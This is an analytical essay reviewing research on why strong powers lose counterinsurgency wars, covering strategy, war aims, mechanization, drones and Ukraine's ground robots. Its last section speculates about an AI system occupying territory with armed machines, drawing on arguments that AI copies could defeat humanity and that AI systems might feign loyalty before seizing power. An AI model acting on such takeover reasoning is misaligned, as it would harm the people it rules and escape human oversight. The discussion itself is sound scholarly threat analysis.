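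Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends mainly on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the other side's armed forces, while an indirect one aims to destroy its will to fight. A strong power can attack the enemy's army or use what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians. The weaker side can defend its territory with regular forces or fight as guerrillas.

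A strong army should quickly beat a weak one in open battle because nothing offsets its advantage. Arreguín-Toft thinks the strong army should also win if it answers guerrilla war with barbarism, which deprives the guerrillas of the people and places that shelter them. In the Caucasus, for example, Russian columns made no progress for years against Muslim fighters who attacked from the forests of Chechnya and then disappeared. The Russians eventually cut down enough trees to bring up heavy artillery, and by 1859 they had destroyed the fighters' mountain strongholds.

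The weaker side does better when the two sides' approaches differ. An army trained to destroy enemy units can't do so if guerrillas avoid battle. Bombing the civilians of a country that defends itself with regular forces also takes a long time, and often makes people more determined. The stronger side's leaders expected an easy victory, so they have to escalate or look incompetent. Either way, opposition at home is likely to grow.

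Arreguín-Toft tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998, counting stalemates as losses for the strong side. The strong side won 76 percent of wars when both sides used the same approach, but only 37 percent when they used opposite ones. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years against 2.7. Foreign help doesn't seem to explain the difference, because weak actors that received none were still three times as likely to win when the approaches differed.

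He also uses strategy to explain why strong states lose more often than they once did. After the Second World War, the great powers prepared for fast mechanized war in Europe, while insurgents from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods. The two sides used opposite approaches in 5.9 percent of the wars in 1800–49 and 22.2 percent in 1950–98. But this shift is too small to explain much of the decline in strong states' win rate. If the strong side had always won 76 percent of the time when both sides used the same approach and 37 percent when they used opposite ones, its overall win rate would have fallen from about 74 to 67 percent. The actual rate in his data fell by about 39 percentage points.

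The coding also leaves room for judgment. Arreguín-Toft divides the American war in Vietnam into four contests. By his account, the United States lost the bombing campaign against the North and the large sweeps against guerrillas in the South. It won the battles against regular units and a campaign against the Viet Cong's leaders and supporters, which he classes as mild barbarism. He counts the whole war as one of opposite approaches. Another researcher might have coded the war differently, especially without knowing who lost.

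When strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft classified the war by the final pair of strategies. The Boer War therefore counts as a same-approach war, because Britain was using concentration camps against guerrillas by the end. But a state has to stay in a war long enough to change its strategy, so its final strategy may depend on its resolve. Lyall and Wilson add that Arreguín-Toft's test compares simple win rates, without adjusting for terrain, regime type or how much stronger one side was.

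According to the theory, barbarism is the only approach that should let a strong power beat guerrillas. Yet the Soviet Union was brutal in Afghanistan and lost. Arreguín-Toft doesn't recommend barbarism, because he thinks it ruins any chance of governing the place afterwards. He prefers having troops live in the villages, as US Marines did in Vietnam, but warns that this is slow and that leaders would have to prepare the public for a long war.

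### Did the strong powers have little at stake?

Arreguín-Toft's main objection to Mack is that strong powers often fight as if their survival were at stake when it isn't. Before the Boer War, British leaders thought their empire depended on India. The sea route to India passed the Cape of Good Hope, so they wanted to hold Cape Colony, and they thought they had to control two small republics inland to do so. American leaders came to believe that their country's credibility depended on South Vietnam. He argues that they limited the war because they feared a bigger one would bring in China, not because they cared little about the result.

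He also doubts that North Vietnam was determined because it was weak. He attributes its resolve to nationalism and to anger at the bombing, which led some people who disliked communist rule to join the resistance.

A defender of Mack could reply that the British and American stakes depended on theories about distant consequences, and leaders can give up a theory when the losses become too great. Britain gave the defeated Boers self-government about five years after the war. The United States kept its main alliances after losing South Vietnam. People whose country is occupied can't decide that the war no longer concerns them.

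Arreguín-Toft's own account of Vietnam also depends on Mack's argument. He judges that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969 and that the United States left because the war had taken too long for the public. Strategy can explain why the war was long, but not why its length made the Americans give up and not the North Vietnamese, who had been fighting for longer and had lost far more people. An occupier with as much at stake as its enemy might have changed its strategy and stayed.

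### Aims that need the other side's cooperation

Sullivan (2007) argues in *War Aims and War Outcomes* that a strong state tends to underestimate how much it will have to sacrifice in a war when its aims require the local people to comply. An army can seize territory or remove a government even if everyone there objects, but it can't establish a government that people will obey, or get them to stop hiding insurgents, unless they choose to comply. Their choice depends heavily on how much they are willing to suffer, which is hard to judge before a war.

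Her data cover 122 wars and military interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The stronger side failed to achieve its aim in 39 percent of them. Success depended most on whether force alone could achieve the aim.

A related 2008 article, summarized in the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Patricia L. Sullivan*, found that interventions with aims that force alone could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75 percent succeeded. Those that depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half succeeded. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* describes a later study of 126 cases by Sullivan and Michael Koch. The great powers almost always succeeded when they wanted to overthrow a government or defend an ally from an imminent threat, but less than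 a third of the time when they tried to impose a political outcome. The exact rates depend on how one classifies the aims, but both studies show a large gap between aims that force can achieve and those that require compliance.

Iraq shows the difference within a single war, under the same president and with the same army. The University of Georgia's *power play* article on Sullivan's research notes that the Americans overthrew Saddam Hussein's government quickly in 2003 but found it much harder to stop sectarian violence and build support for a new government.

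A state's aims can change during a war. The United States removed the Taliban government within about three months in 2001, then spent almost twenty years supporting its replacement. A researcher could count this as a success followed by a failure or as a single failed war, depending on when they record the aim. Leaders may also adopt more ambitious political aims because their first military success didn't end the resistance, in which case the difficulty of the war caused the change in aims.

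Sullivan's theory implies that the weaker side's resolve, meaning its willingness to suffer, matters most when the stronger side needs its cooperation, as most occupiers do if they want to govern. An autocratic occupier would then be in much the same position as a democratic one.

### Mechanized armies and the people around them

An occupier may also fail because it can't tell insurgents from the civilians they live among, which is known as the identification problem. Lyall and Wilson attribute this failure largely to mechanization. Until the First World War, armies bought or seized much of their food, water and fodder from local people. This was often brutal, but it kept soldiers in constant contact with the population, so they learned who held power and which groups disliked each other.

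A mechanized army has to bring in fuel and spare parts that it can't get locally. It also needs many soldiers to drive and repair its vehicles, which leaves fewer to walk through villages. The rest live mostly on large, protected bases. As a result, the army hears less from the population, has more trouble checking what it hears, and is more likely to punish the wrong people.

To test this, Lyall and Wilson counted how many soldiers each state had for every tank or other armored vehicle in the year before the war. They sorted 167 wars since 1918 into four groups by this ratio, from the least mechanized (at least 834 soldiers per vehicle) to the most (11 to 108). Holding other factors fixed, they estimated that moving from the least to the most mechanized group would cut a state's chance of winning by about half. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval running from a 7 percent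 reduction to an 89 percent one.

Lyall and Wilson found a similar pattern with helicopters. After 1945, states that used more than 25 in a war won 4 of 32 wars, compared with 41 of 103 for the others. States may send helicopters because a war is already difficult, so this comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The vehicle result avoids that problem because it uses counts from before the war. It also held when they allowed for differences between decades, which makes it less likely that mechanization stands in for something else that changed over time.

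Their data also bear on Caverley's theory that voters push armies to mechanize. If they do, democracies should have more mechanized armies, but mechanization had almost no correlation with the Polity score (−0.03), and some of the most mechanized armies belonged to poor countries such as Angola and Yemen. Controlling for mechanization when testing the effect of democracy is therefore more reasonable, although a simple correlation could miss an effect confined to rich countries.

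To see whether mechanization affects what soldiers learn, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighboring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division was the most mechanized unit in the US Army, while the 101st Airborne Division was one of the least mechanized.

| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| People in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
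| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed during its tour | 84 | 34 |

The 4th Infantry's patrols include those of attached units, which brought its force to 35,000 soldiers. The division used displays of armor to intimidate the local population and flush out insurgents. An officer of the 101st said that nobody can make contact with people "at 20-30 miles an hour." The 101st handed out the number of an anonymous phone line on its foot patrols. Tips from Iraqis rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 a week in September and 370 a week in January 2004.

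With less information, the 4th Infantry arrested many people who had done nothing. A Defense Department official estimated that 80 percent of the prisoners taken by the division's artillery brigade had just been in the wrong place. If the same was true of the whole division, it arrested about 26 innocent people a day along with 7 insurgents. Attackers struck about five times a day in the 101st's area, while the 4th Infantry recorded the highest attack rate of any American division.

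A river divided the small city of Sharqat between the 101st and the 4th Infantry. The 101st regularly patrolled the eastern half on foot, while the 4th Infantry occasionally drove through the western half. As crime and insurgent activity grew in the west, the mayor repeatedly asked the occupation authorities to put the whole city under the 101st. They refused because they didn't want to set a precedent.

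Regime type and war aims can't explain the difference, since both divisions belonged to the same army. But the 4th Infantry had to control Tikrit, near Saddam's birthplace and home to many of his generals, while the 101st's area included many Kurds, who had long opposed him. The divisions also had different commanders. One of the researchers, Isaiah Wilson, had been chief of plans for the 101st, and many of the figures come from the division's own records. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive.

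The 101st's success also didn't last. In November 2004, several months after the division had handed over to a much smaller force, insurgents overran police stations in Mosul, the largest city in its former area, and most of the police deserted. This may mean that the foot patrols had been effective, or that little of what they achieved could survive without American soldiers.

Gathering this information also got more soldiers killed. The 101st lost more than twice as many soldiers as the 4th Infantry, and Lyall and Wilson think its lack of armor was part of the reason. A government determined to avoid casualties may therefore keep its soldiers in vehicles and learn less about the insurgents. Casualty sensitivity would then help the insurgents long before anyone at home demands a withdrawal.

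### Troop numbers and local allies

Lyall and Wilson recommend more infantry, but simply sending more soldiers seems to help only a little. Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) studied 171 campaigns since the First World War and found that states with more troops relative to the population did only somewhat better. Caverley's rule of thumb of 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 inhabitants gave no particular advantage over other force sizes.

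Governments often send reinforcements when a war is going badly, which would make large forces look less useful than they are. Still, the two divisions in Iraq fit Friedman's result. The 101st had about 3 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, while the 4th Infantry and its attached units had about 10. If Lyall and Wilson are right, what the soldiers did each day mattered more than their number.

The 101st also had more local help. Its area had about 70,000 Kurdish fighters, most of them friendly to the Americans, and 40 to 90 of its daily patrols included Iraqi forces. In *"Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion"* (2013), Paul MacDonald looks to colonial institutions and local allies, more than to mechanization, to explain why occupiers once beat insurgents and later lost to them.

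In the 2014 book *Networks of Domination*, MacDonald argues that European empires conquered territory most easily where they already had ties to local elites and where those elites were divided. The British army that retook Delhi from Indian rebels in 1857, for example, relied heavily on Sikh, Punjabi Muslim and Gurkha soldiers. These soldiers knew the languages and much of the country, so the army's local knowledge didn't depend on whether it had vehicles.

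Lyall and Wilson also mention that nineteenth-century armies recruited local forces, so their disagreement with MacDonald is partly about causes. They think armies had allies because they lived in close contact with the population. If MacDonald is right, contact won't help much where local leaders see no advantage in working with the occupier, and a mechanized army can do well where leaders do see an advantage.

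Iraq in 2007 offers some evidence. The United States sent about 30,000 more troops, and many Sunni tribes and former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda and began working with the Americans. About 100,000 men eventually joined the local forces that formed this way. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro concluded in *Testing the Surge* (2012) that neither change would have reduced the violence so quickly without the other. The new allies knew who the insurgents were, and the additional troops protected these allies from retaliation. Violence fell even though the American army was as foreign as before and still had its vehicles.

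### Why occupation itself predicts defeat

Lyall and Wilson estimated that, in wars since 1918, being an external occupier cut a state's chance of winning by more than half. At least four things could cause this. Foreign rule may provoke nationalist resistance, foreign soldiers may not know the language or the people, and local people may refuse to collaborate with them. An occupier can also withdraw, and only this last cause concerns its resolve.

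The estimate shrank and lost statistical significance when Lyall and Wilson adjusted for countries with unusually good or bad records against insurgents. However, they chose those countries because of their records, so the adjustment may have removed part of a real effect.

Lyall and Wilson found no disadvantage for occupiers before 1918. Foreign soldiers have always lacked local knowledge and have nearly always been able to leave, which suggests that something else changed. They think it was nationalism, which spread with mass literacy and economic development. A loss of local allies would also fit the timing, as would their claim that armies used to learn more from the population. But the pre-1918 estimate is very imprecise, because states won most of their wars and there were few defeats to study.

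David Edelstein's book *Occupational Hazards* (2008) gives nationalism a central role in explaining why occupations fail. He counts 26 completed occupations since 1815 in which the occupier had no long-term claim to the territory, and judges 7 of them successful, including those of West Germany and Japan after the Second World War. He argues that people tolerate foreign rule when they fear another country more than the occupier and believe that the occupier will leave. Many West Germans and Japanese feared the Soviet Union.

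Edelstein's count doesn't measure the handicap that Lyall and Wilson found, because it doesn't compare occupiers with governments at home, leaves out colonies, and includes many occupations that faced no insurgency. An occupier may also fail because it tried to rebuild a whole political system, which Sullivan would expect to be difficult. But the successful occupations suggest that being foreign isn't always a serious handicap.

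One way to isolate the effect of nationalism is to see whether people react differently to the same harm when foreigners cause it. In a survey of 204 villages in Pashtun areas of Afghanistan, Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai (2013) asked about support for each side indirectly, because honest answers could be dangerous. People harmed by NATO forces supported them less and the Taliban more, but harm from the Taliban did not increase support for NATO. This would fit with people excusing their own side. Greater fear of the Taliban may also have affected their answers, although the indirect questions were meant to reduce that problem.

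Evidence on local knowledge comes from Chechnya. In a 2010 article, *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, Lyall compared sweeps of villages by Russian soldiers with similar sweeps by Chechens fighting for Russia. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 percent after the Chechen sweeps relative to the Russian ones. Lyall tentatively suggests that the Chechens, some of them former insurgents, could identify insurgents and make believable threats against people who helped them.

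Russia got its knowledge by recruiting Chechens, so this result makes it hard to tell whether occupiers lose from ignorance or from a lack of collaborators. A better test would compare foreign units that have similar local allies but differ in language skills or length of service. The units that know more should do better if knowledge matters by itself, but about the same if collaborators supply whatever the army needs to know.

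The insurgents' strength at the end of a war could help test whether occupiers lose because they can easily leave. Occupiers that lose because they can't find the insurgents should mostly give up while the movement is still strong. If they lose because they can go home, some should also leave after nearly destroying the enemy, as France did in Algeria. Portugal's war in Guinea-Bissau fits the first pattern better, since the insurgents there were gaining ground. Lyall and Wilson's data record only each war's result, so they can't show which pattern is more common.

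Another test would compare foreign armies that could leave easily with those that could not. Many people in western Ukraine and Tibet regarded the Soviet and Chinese armies as foreign, but both governments treated the territory as their own and won. Both also had the advantage of a common border. If a dataset counts such occupiers as home governments once they have annexed the territory, the remaining occupiers will mostly be those that kept the option of leaving.

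Expecting the occupier to leave can also make people less willing to collaborate. Officers from the 101st and similar units told Lyall and Wilson that Iraqis stopped giving them information as the end of a deployment approached, because they didn't yet trust the incoming division. The soldiers were no more foreign than before, and they knew the area better than when they had arrived. This evidence is anecdotal, and the 101st's records show tips still rising in January 2004, shortly before it left. But the reasoning is sound, because an informer who expects his protectors to leave has to think about who will be there afterwards.

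Announced withdrawals could therefore show which problem is worse. If nationalism is the main problem, a believable promise to leave should reduce resistance, as Edelstein argues, but if the main problem is finding collaborators, it should drive them away. The 2020 agreement to leave Afghanistan largely ended Taliban attacks on American troops, but not on the Afghan government. In 2022, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction concluded that the decision to withdraw was the most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse. Many Afghan soldiers and officials had made their own deals with the Taliban before the last Americans left.

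## What changes when a state fights with machines instead of its own soldiers?

If losing soldiers helps drive an occupier out, a state that fights with machines should be able to stay longer. Human states have already partly tried this. The United States bombed insurgents in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia for years with very few American deaths, and Ukraine now sends robots on many of the trips that used to kill its soldiers. These campaigns can show how long a government persists when few of its own people die, but because none was an occupation, they can't show whether machines can control a hostile population.

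### Is force more popular when no soldiers are at risk?

The military analyst Peter Singer has warned that politicians will treat war less seriously once they no longer have to write condolence letters. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested whether voters would also treat it less seriously. They told Americans that al-Qaeda had set up training camps in Yemen and that the United States planned to attack them. Some respondents read that drones would carry out the attack, and others that crewed aircraft or paratroopers would. The two samples were a representative group of 1,000 adults and 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

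In the representative sample, people who read about ground troops had 28 percent lower odds of giving the attack the fullest support than people who read about drones. For example, if 40 percent of the drone group had given the fullest support, about 32 percent of the ground troop group would have. The gap was somewhat larger in the online sample. Attacks by crewed aircraft got about as much support as drone attacks, probably because insurgents rarely shoot down American planes.

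Respondents expected more American casualties from a ground attack but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths. This suggests that they preferred drones because they expected fewer American casualties, although the drone story also told them that no Americans would be at risk. In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke left out American casualties and asked 1,000 people to choose between the two attacks in each of several pairs. Ground troops were again less popular, but the chance of success and a high risk of civilian deaths mattered more. They call the effect of drones modest and think it could determine whether a country fights, but only when opinion is closely divided.

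Even this modest estimate may be too high. People who read that the government has chosen drones may conclude that the target is unusually dangerous for soldiers, and so imagine a different mission from people who read about paratroopers. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh 2020) reports three new experiments in which the weather determined the choice of weapon. Support for the attack no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

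Results from Europe also leave the role of casualties unclear. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about retaliation for a fictional terrorist attack. People in all three countries preferred drone strikes to traditional operations, but telling them that drones protect soldiers' lives did not significantly increase that preference. Respondents may already have known this, or they may have preferred drones for other reasons.

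These experiments measure support for launching an attack, but an occupier needs support that lasts. Polls on the actual drone campaigns give a rough idea of how long it can last. In Pew surveys, 56 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists abroad in February 2013 and 58 percent in May 2015, almost eleven years after the strikes in Pakistan began. Disapproval rose from 26 to 35 percent between the two surveys, but majority support still lasted longer than it did for the wars in Vietnam and Iraq.

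### Weapons that choose their own targets

Most of these studies concern drones that a human pilot controls remotely. People are warier of weapons that kill without a human decision. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. A system that finds and destroys enemy units by itself was rated lowest in every country, though its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system on a battlefield, and people would probably approve less of machines patrolling an occupied town.

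Regime type doesn't seem to matter much here either. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support, and the Chinese and the Taiwanese were both more favorable than the Europeans. The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society. People who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected rival countries to build such weapons anyway. *AI on the Battlefield?*, an American survey of 2,500 people, also found that support for autonomous weapons was associated with a favorable view of AI and a sense of foreign competition.

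Public support for autonomous weapons may depend more on the weapons' mistakes than on whom they fight. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. An army that can't tell insurgents from civilians would often hit the wrong target.

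The public may also find it harder to hold anyone responsible for civilian deaths. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three American experiments in which people blamed the operator less for these deaths when the machine had more autonomy. That could weaken the outrage that Merom thinks drives democracies out of small wars, unless people blame the government instead.

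### Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia

The CIA carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018. Independent estimates of the dead range from roughly 2,400 to 4,000, including several hundred civilians. In December 2009, a suicide bomber killed seven CIA officers and contractors at a base in Afghanistan that supported the strikes, the worst American loss connected with the campaign. The following year, the number of strikes more than doubled to about 120.

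The strikes did considerable damage to al-Qaeda. *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) also found that militant attacks became less frequent and less deadly in the areas and weeks with drone strikes between 2007 and 2011. But the Pakistani Taliban survived even though American drones killed three successive leaders. The Pakistani army took the group's main strongholds with ground offensives in 2009 and 2014, but the group grew strong again after the Afghan Taliban captured Kabul in 2021.

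In Yemen, the United States carried out a single drone strike in 2002 and began a sustained campaign against the local branch of al-Qaeda in 2009. The group still captured Mukalla, a large port, in April 2015 and held it for a year, until Yemeni troops backed by the United Arab Emirates drove it out. The United States rarely sent soldiers into Yemen, but an American commando died in a raid there in January 2017.

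The United States began air strikes in Somalia in 2007 and carried out more in 2025 than in any previous year. Somali and African Union troops drove al-Shabaab, the Islamist group the strikes targeted, out of the capital, Mogadishu, in 2011. The group still held much of the countryside and retook several towns in early 2025. A handful of Americans have died in the campaign, compared with more than 3,000 African Union soldiers by some estimates.

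These campaigns were long even compared with irregular civil wars, which last about nine and a half years on average in Balcells and Kalyvas's data. They are famous partly for their length, so they may be longer than most such campaigns. It is also hard to attribute their length to low casualties, because Americans saw terrorism as a direct threat after September 11 and much of the fighting was secret.

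None of the three campaigns destroyed the insurgents, but this doesn't show that drones are ineffective. Governments tend to rely on drones where they don't think the stakes justify an invasion, and those are also the places where they make the least effort to win. The campaigns often aimed only to stop particular groups from attacking the United States.

The war against the Islamic State from 2014 to 2019 had a better result. American aircraft and advisers helped Iraqi and Syrian forces retake all the territory the group held. About 20 Americans died in combat, while the Kurdish-led force that did most of the ground fighting in Syria said it had lost about 11,000 fighters. The Islamic State was easier to find than most insurgents because it was defending cities. After it lost the cities, its survivors went back to guerrilla attacks.

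### Seven weeks against the Houthis

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls Yemen's capital and most of the country's population, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. On March 15, 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger air campaign than the United States had previously fought against them. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 52 days. On May 6, Trump announced a ceasefire that Oman had mediated.

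As far as is publicly known, Houthi fire killed no Americans during the campaign. But the Houthis shot down at least seven Reaper drones, which cost about $30 million each. An aircraft carrier also lost two fighter jets worth more than $60 million each in accidents, one of them reportedly while the ship was turning to avoid Houthi fire. American officials told reporters that the campaign had cost about $1 billion in its first month, mostly for munitions.

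The New York Times reported in *Why Trump Suddenly Declared Victory Over the Houthi Militia* (2025) that Trump had wanted results within 30 days, while the responsible general had proposed a campaign of eight to ten months. After a month, the United States still didn't control the skies over Yemen. Some officials worried about using up precision weapons that the country might need in a war with China.

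The Houthis agreed to stop attacking American ships but kept firing missiles at Israel. In July, they sank two merchant ships within days. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, estimated that the American strikes had killed at least 224 civilians.

So a democracy gave up a larger goal within two months, with no combat deaths and no large protests at home. Mack's argument about competing uses of resources explains this better than casualty sensitivity does. But the Houthis had missiles and Iranian support, and governed millions of people, so they could do more damage to aircraft and ships than most guerrillas can.

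Opponents may also be more willing to attack machines than people. In a survey for *Proliferated Drones*, a project of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), almost 52 percent of Americans were willing to send drones into contested airspace, about ten points more than for crewed aircraft. In disputed territory, 72 percent would support shooting down an adversary's drone, compared with 45 percent for a crewed aircraft. If insurgents and their foreign backers think similarly, an occupier that relies on machines will lose more of them.

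### Ukraine's robots and the people behind them

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The great majority were supply runs, because Russian drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. The robots typically carry 200 to 300 kilograms each, so a thousand supply runs a day would move 200 to 300 tons. They also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, scout, and sometimes attack.

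These figures come from the Ukrainian Defense Ministry. They count successful missions, for which units earn points to spend on equipment, so units have a strong reason to report them. The figures also don't include how many robots were lost.

Ukraine uses aerial drones on a much larger scale. In *War robotics*, Viktor Yehorov cites official figures of more than 304,000 drone missions in November 2025 and says that uncrewed systems carry out about 60 percent of strikes. Yehorov chairs the supervisory board of a robotics company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

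Robots have also begun to do some of the infantry's work. Ukrainian officers say that a single robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. In *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, Kirichenko (2026) describes this as a sign of the robots' potential but argues that they can't replace infantry. In May 2026, Ukrainian troops near Kupiansk cleared a fortified Russian position without sending any soldiers onto the battlefield, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026).

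People still control the robots, repair them and decide when to shoot. A company commander with the call sign Grek told News Anyway that robots can take on the most dangerous parts of a mission while humans provide "judgment, control, and responsibility." Ukraine's defense minister wants robots to handle all front-line logistics, which would still leave people in most other jobs.

The war of attrition therefore continues, but equipment makes up more of Ukraine's losses. Ukraine had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots by July 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). News Anyway puts the figure at 25,000 for the first half of the year. It also reports that the ministry spent about $330 million on more than 181,000 drones, robots and electronic warfare systems that units ordered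 directly from manufacturers, an average of about $1,800 each. One of the Reapers that the Houthis shot down cost as much as 16,000 of these items.

An army that sends machines forward can still lose their trained operators, who are harder to replace than the machines. Russia's Rubikon drone unit deliberately targets Ukrainian drone crews. Censor.NET reports a continuing need for operators, and Ukraine certified its first schools for ground-robot operators only in 2025.

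Another Ukrainian commander, call sign Mathematician, said the army could not exist without its robots. He may be right, but Ukraine was short of soldiers and is fighting for its survival. Its robots help a determined country keep fighting, which is different from making a country with little at stake more willing to fight. The war is also mostly conventional, and Russia has many drones too.

### Longer wars or more victories?

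The drone campaigns suggest adding another term to the staying rule:

h × V + s > c

where s is what a year of fighting is worth even if the war doesn't end, for example because it prevents some attacks. Suppose winning is worth 5, the yearly chance of winning is 1 percent, and s is 0.1. Another year is then worth 0.15. A government would abandon a ground war that cost 1 a year but continue a drone campaign that cost 0.1. It could go on for decades without expecting to win, as long as the strikes kept preventing attacks.

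Machines lower c, the yearly cost, when they replace soldiers whose deaths the government would have to justify. The Houthi campaign shows that c can stay high if the enemy keeps destroying expensive equipment or the munitions are needed elsewhere. Cheaper machines like Ukraine's would reduce that problem, but they have a much shorter range than a Reaper and need crews closer to the fighting.

There is less evidence that machines raise h, the chance of winning. In Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and the war against the Islamic State, the armies that took territory from the insurgents were mostly local or regional, and they suffered most of the deaths on their side. Air strikes helped them, sometimes a great deal. But a state that keeps its own soldiers out of danger by relying on air strikes still depends on its allies' willingness to lose soldiers.

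The robots near Kupiansk suggest that machines may come to depend less on infantry to take ground, but holding a town full of civilians is a different task. The Russians in that position were enemy soldiers in a known place, so nobody had to work out which locals were helping them. Drones can watch a village for weeks, but like soldiers who never leave their vehicles, they give villagers little chance to tell them anything.

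## What follows if the occupier is an AI system?

Suppose an AI system controls a territory through armed machines, and some of the residents are fighting to take it back. The system answers to no voters, has no soldiers whose families would mourn them, and never tires of the war. It may be a single program or many copies working towards the same end. Saying the system values something means only that it acts to get or keep that thing.

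No AI system has ever held a territory against an uprising. The armed machines in Ukraine and over Yemen belong to human governments with budgets, armies and critics. Any forecast of how an AI occupier would do is therefore an inference from what defeated human occupiers.

An insurgency also requires a weaker side that can survive for a while. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers only AI systems with roughly human-level power. He argues that as the gap in power grows, the stronger side loses less and less by fighting, until strategy matters as little as it does to a person stepping on an anthill. Humans probably couldn't sustain a long guerrilla war against a system that strong.

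Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much more capable than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he compares the computing power it takes to create a human-level system with the power it takes to run one. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run each copy:

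10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make a similar estimate for the largest AI company in 2030. Their range is wide, from one million to ten billion copies, mainly because estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. They think the upper end is more plausible.

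Even the lower figure would be a large planning staff, but these copies have no bodies, and an occupier has to control streets and villages. In Friedman's study of counterinsurgency campaigns, even large numbers of soldiers helped only a little. Karnofsky also assumes that the AI systems coordinate against humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed.

### Voters, grief and mutiny

Some of the things that defeat human occupiers would not affect this one, while others might:

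| What has hurt human occupiers | Would it affect an AI occupier? |
|---|---|
| Voters who want the war to end | No |
| Grief over the occupier's own dead | No |
| Mutinies, desertions and coups | No, if the machines obey |
| Money and equipment | Yes, though perhaps less |
| Other uses for the same resources | Yes |
| Telling insurgents from civilians | Probably, though perhaps less |
| Need for local workers and collaborators | Depends on how much machines can do |
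| Outsiders who help the insurgents | Yes, unless it controls the whole world |

An AI occupier's lack of voters may matter less than one would expect, since governments without voters have also given up wars. Governments have often fought on for years after grief turned the public against a war.

Mutiny has ended wars more directly. Portugal's captains overthrew the government that was sending them to Africa, and Assad fell when his soldiers left their posts. Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, officials sometimes refuse orders they consider unethical, and the economy needs workers. A ruler who could replace all these people with loyal AI systems would no longer need their consent. Strikes would also be much less effective, because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

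Their report is about human leaders who use AI to seize power, but an AI system with its own machines would escape the same check. They also consider a case that connects the two, in which a leader could stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and rule until those systems take power themselves.

This check on rulers has never been very reliable. Stalin's police and soldiers carried out mass deportations in western Ukraine, and the French army tortured prisoners in Algiers. Refusal matters most when a ruler is already in trouble, as Assad was in December 2024. An AI occupier would have its greatest advantage over human ones at such moments, because its forces wouldn't desert.

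But an audience at home can also keep an occupier in a war, as it did in Portugal under Caetano. An AI system with no reputation to protect at home wouldn't have that reason to stay. It wouldn't tire, but it could still conclude that it was unlikely to win, and it might then leave sooner than a human government would.

### Money, information and human labor

Mack's argument about competing goals applies almost unchanged to an AI occupier, because it doesn't depend on voters. Goldstein makes the same point in terms of the economists' trade-off between guns and butter, where resources used for one can't be used for the other. An AI system that values anything besides the territory has other uses for the machines, energy and computing power the occupation uses.

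Machines may become cheap enough to make this a minor problem. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. By Caverley's rule of thumb, a region of two million people would need 40,000 robots. Running them day and night would take about 350 million robot-hours a year, which would cost $6.3 billion at $18 an hour or $350 million at $1.

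These figures exclude the cost of robots that insurgents destroy, which was a large part of the cost of the American campaign against the Houthis. They also hold only if a robot can do a soldier's job. Davidson and colleagues say that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every physical task.

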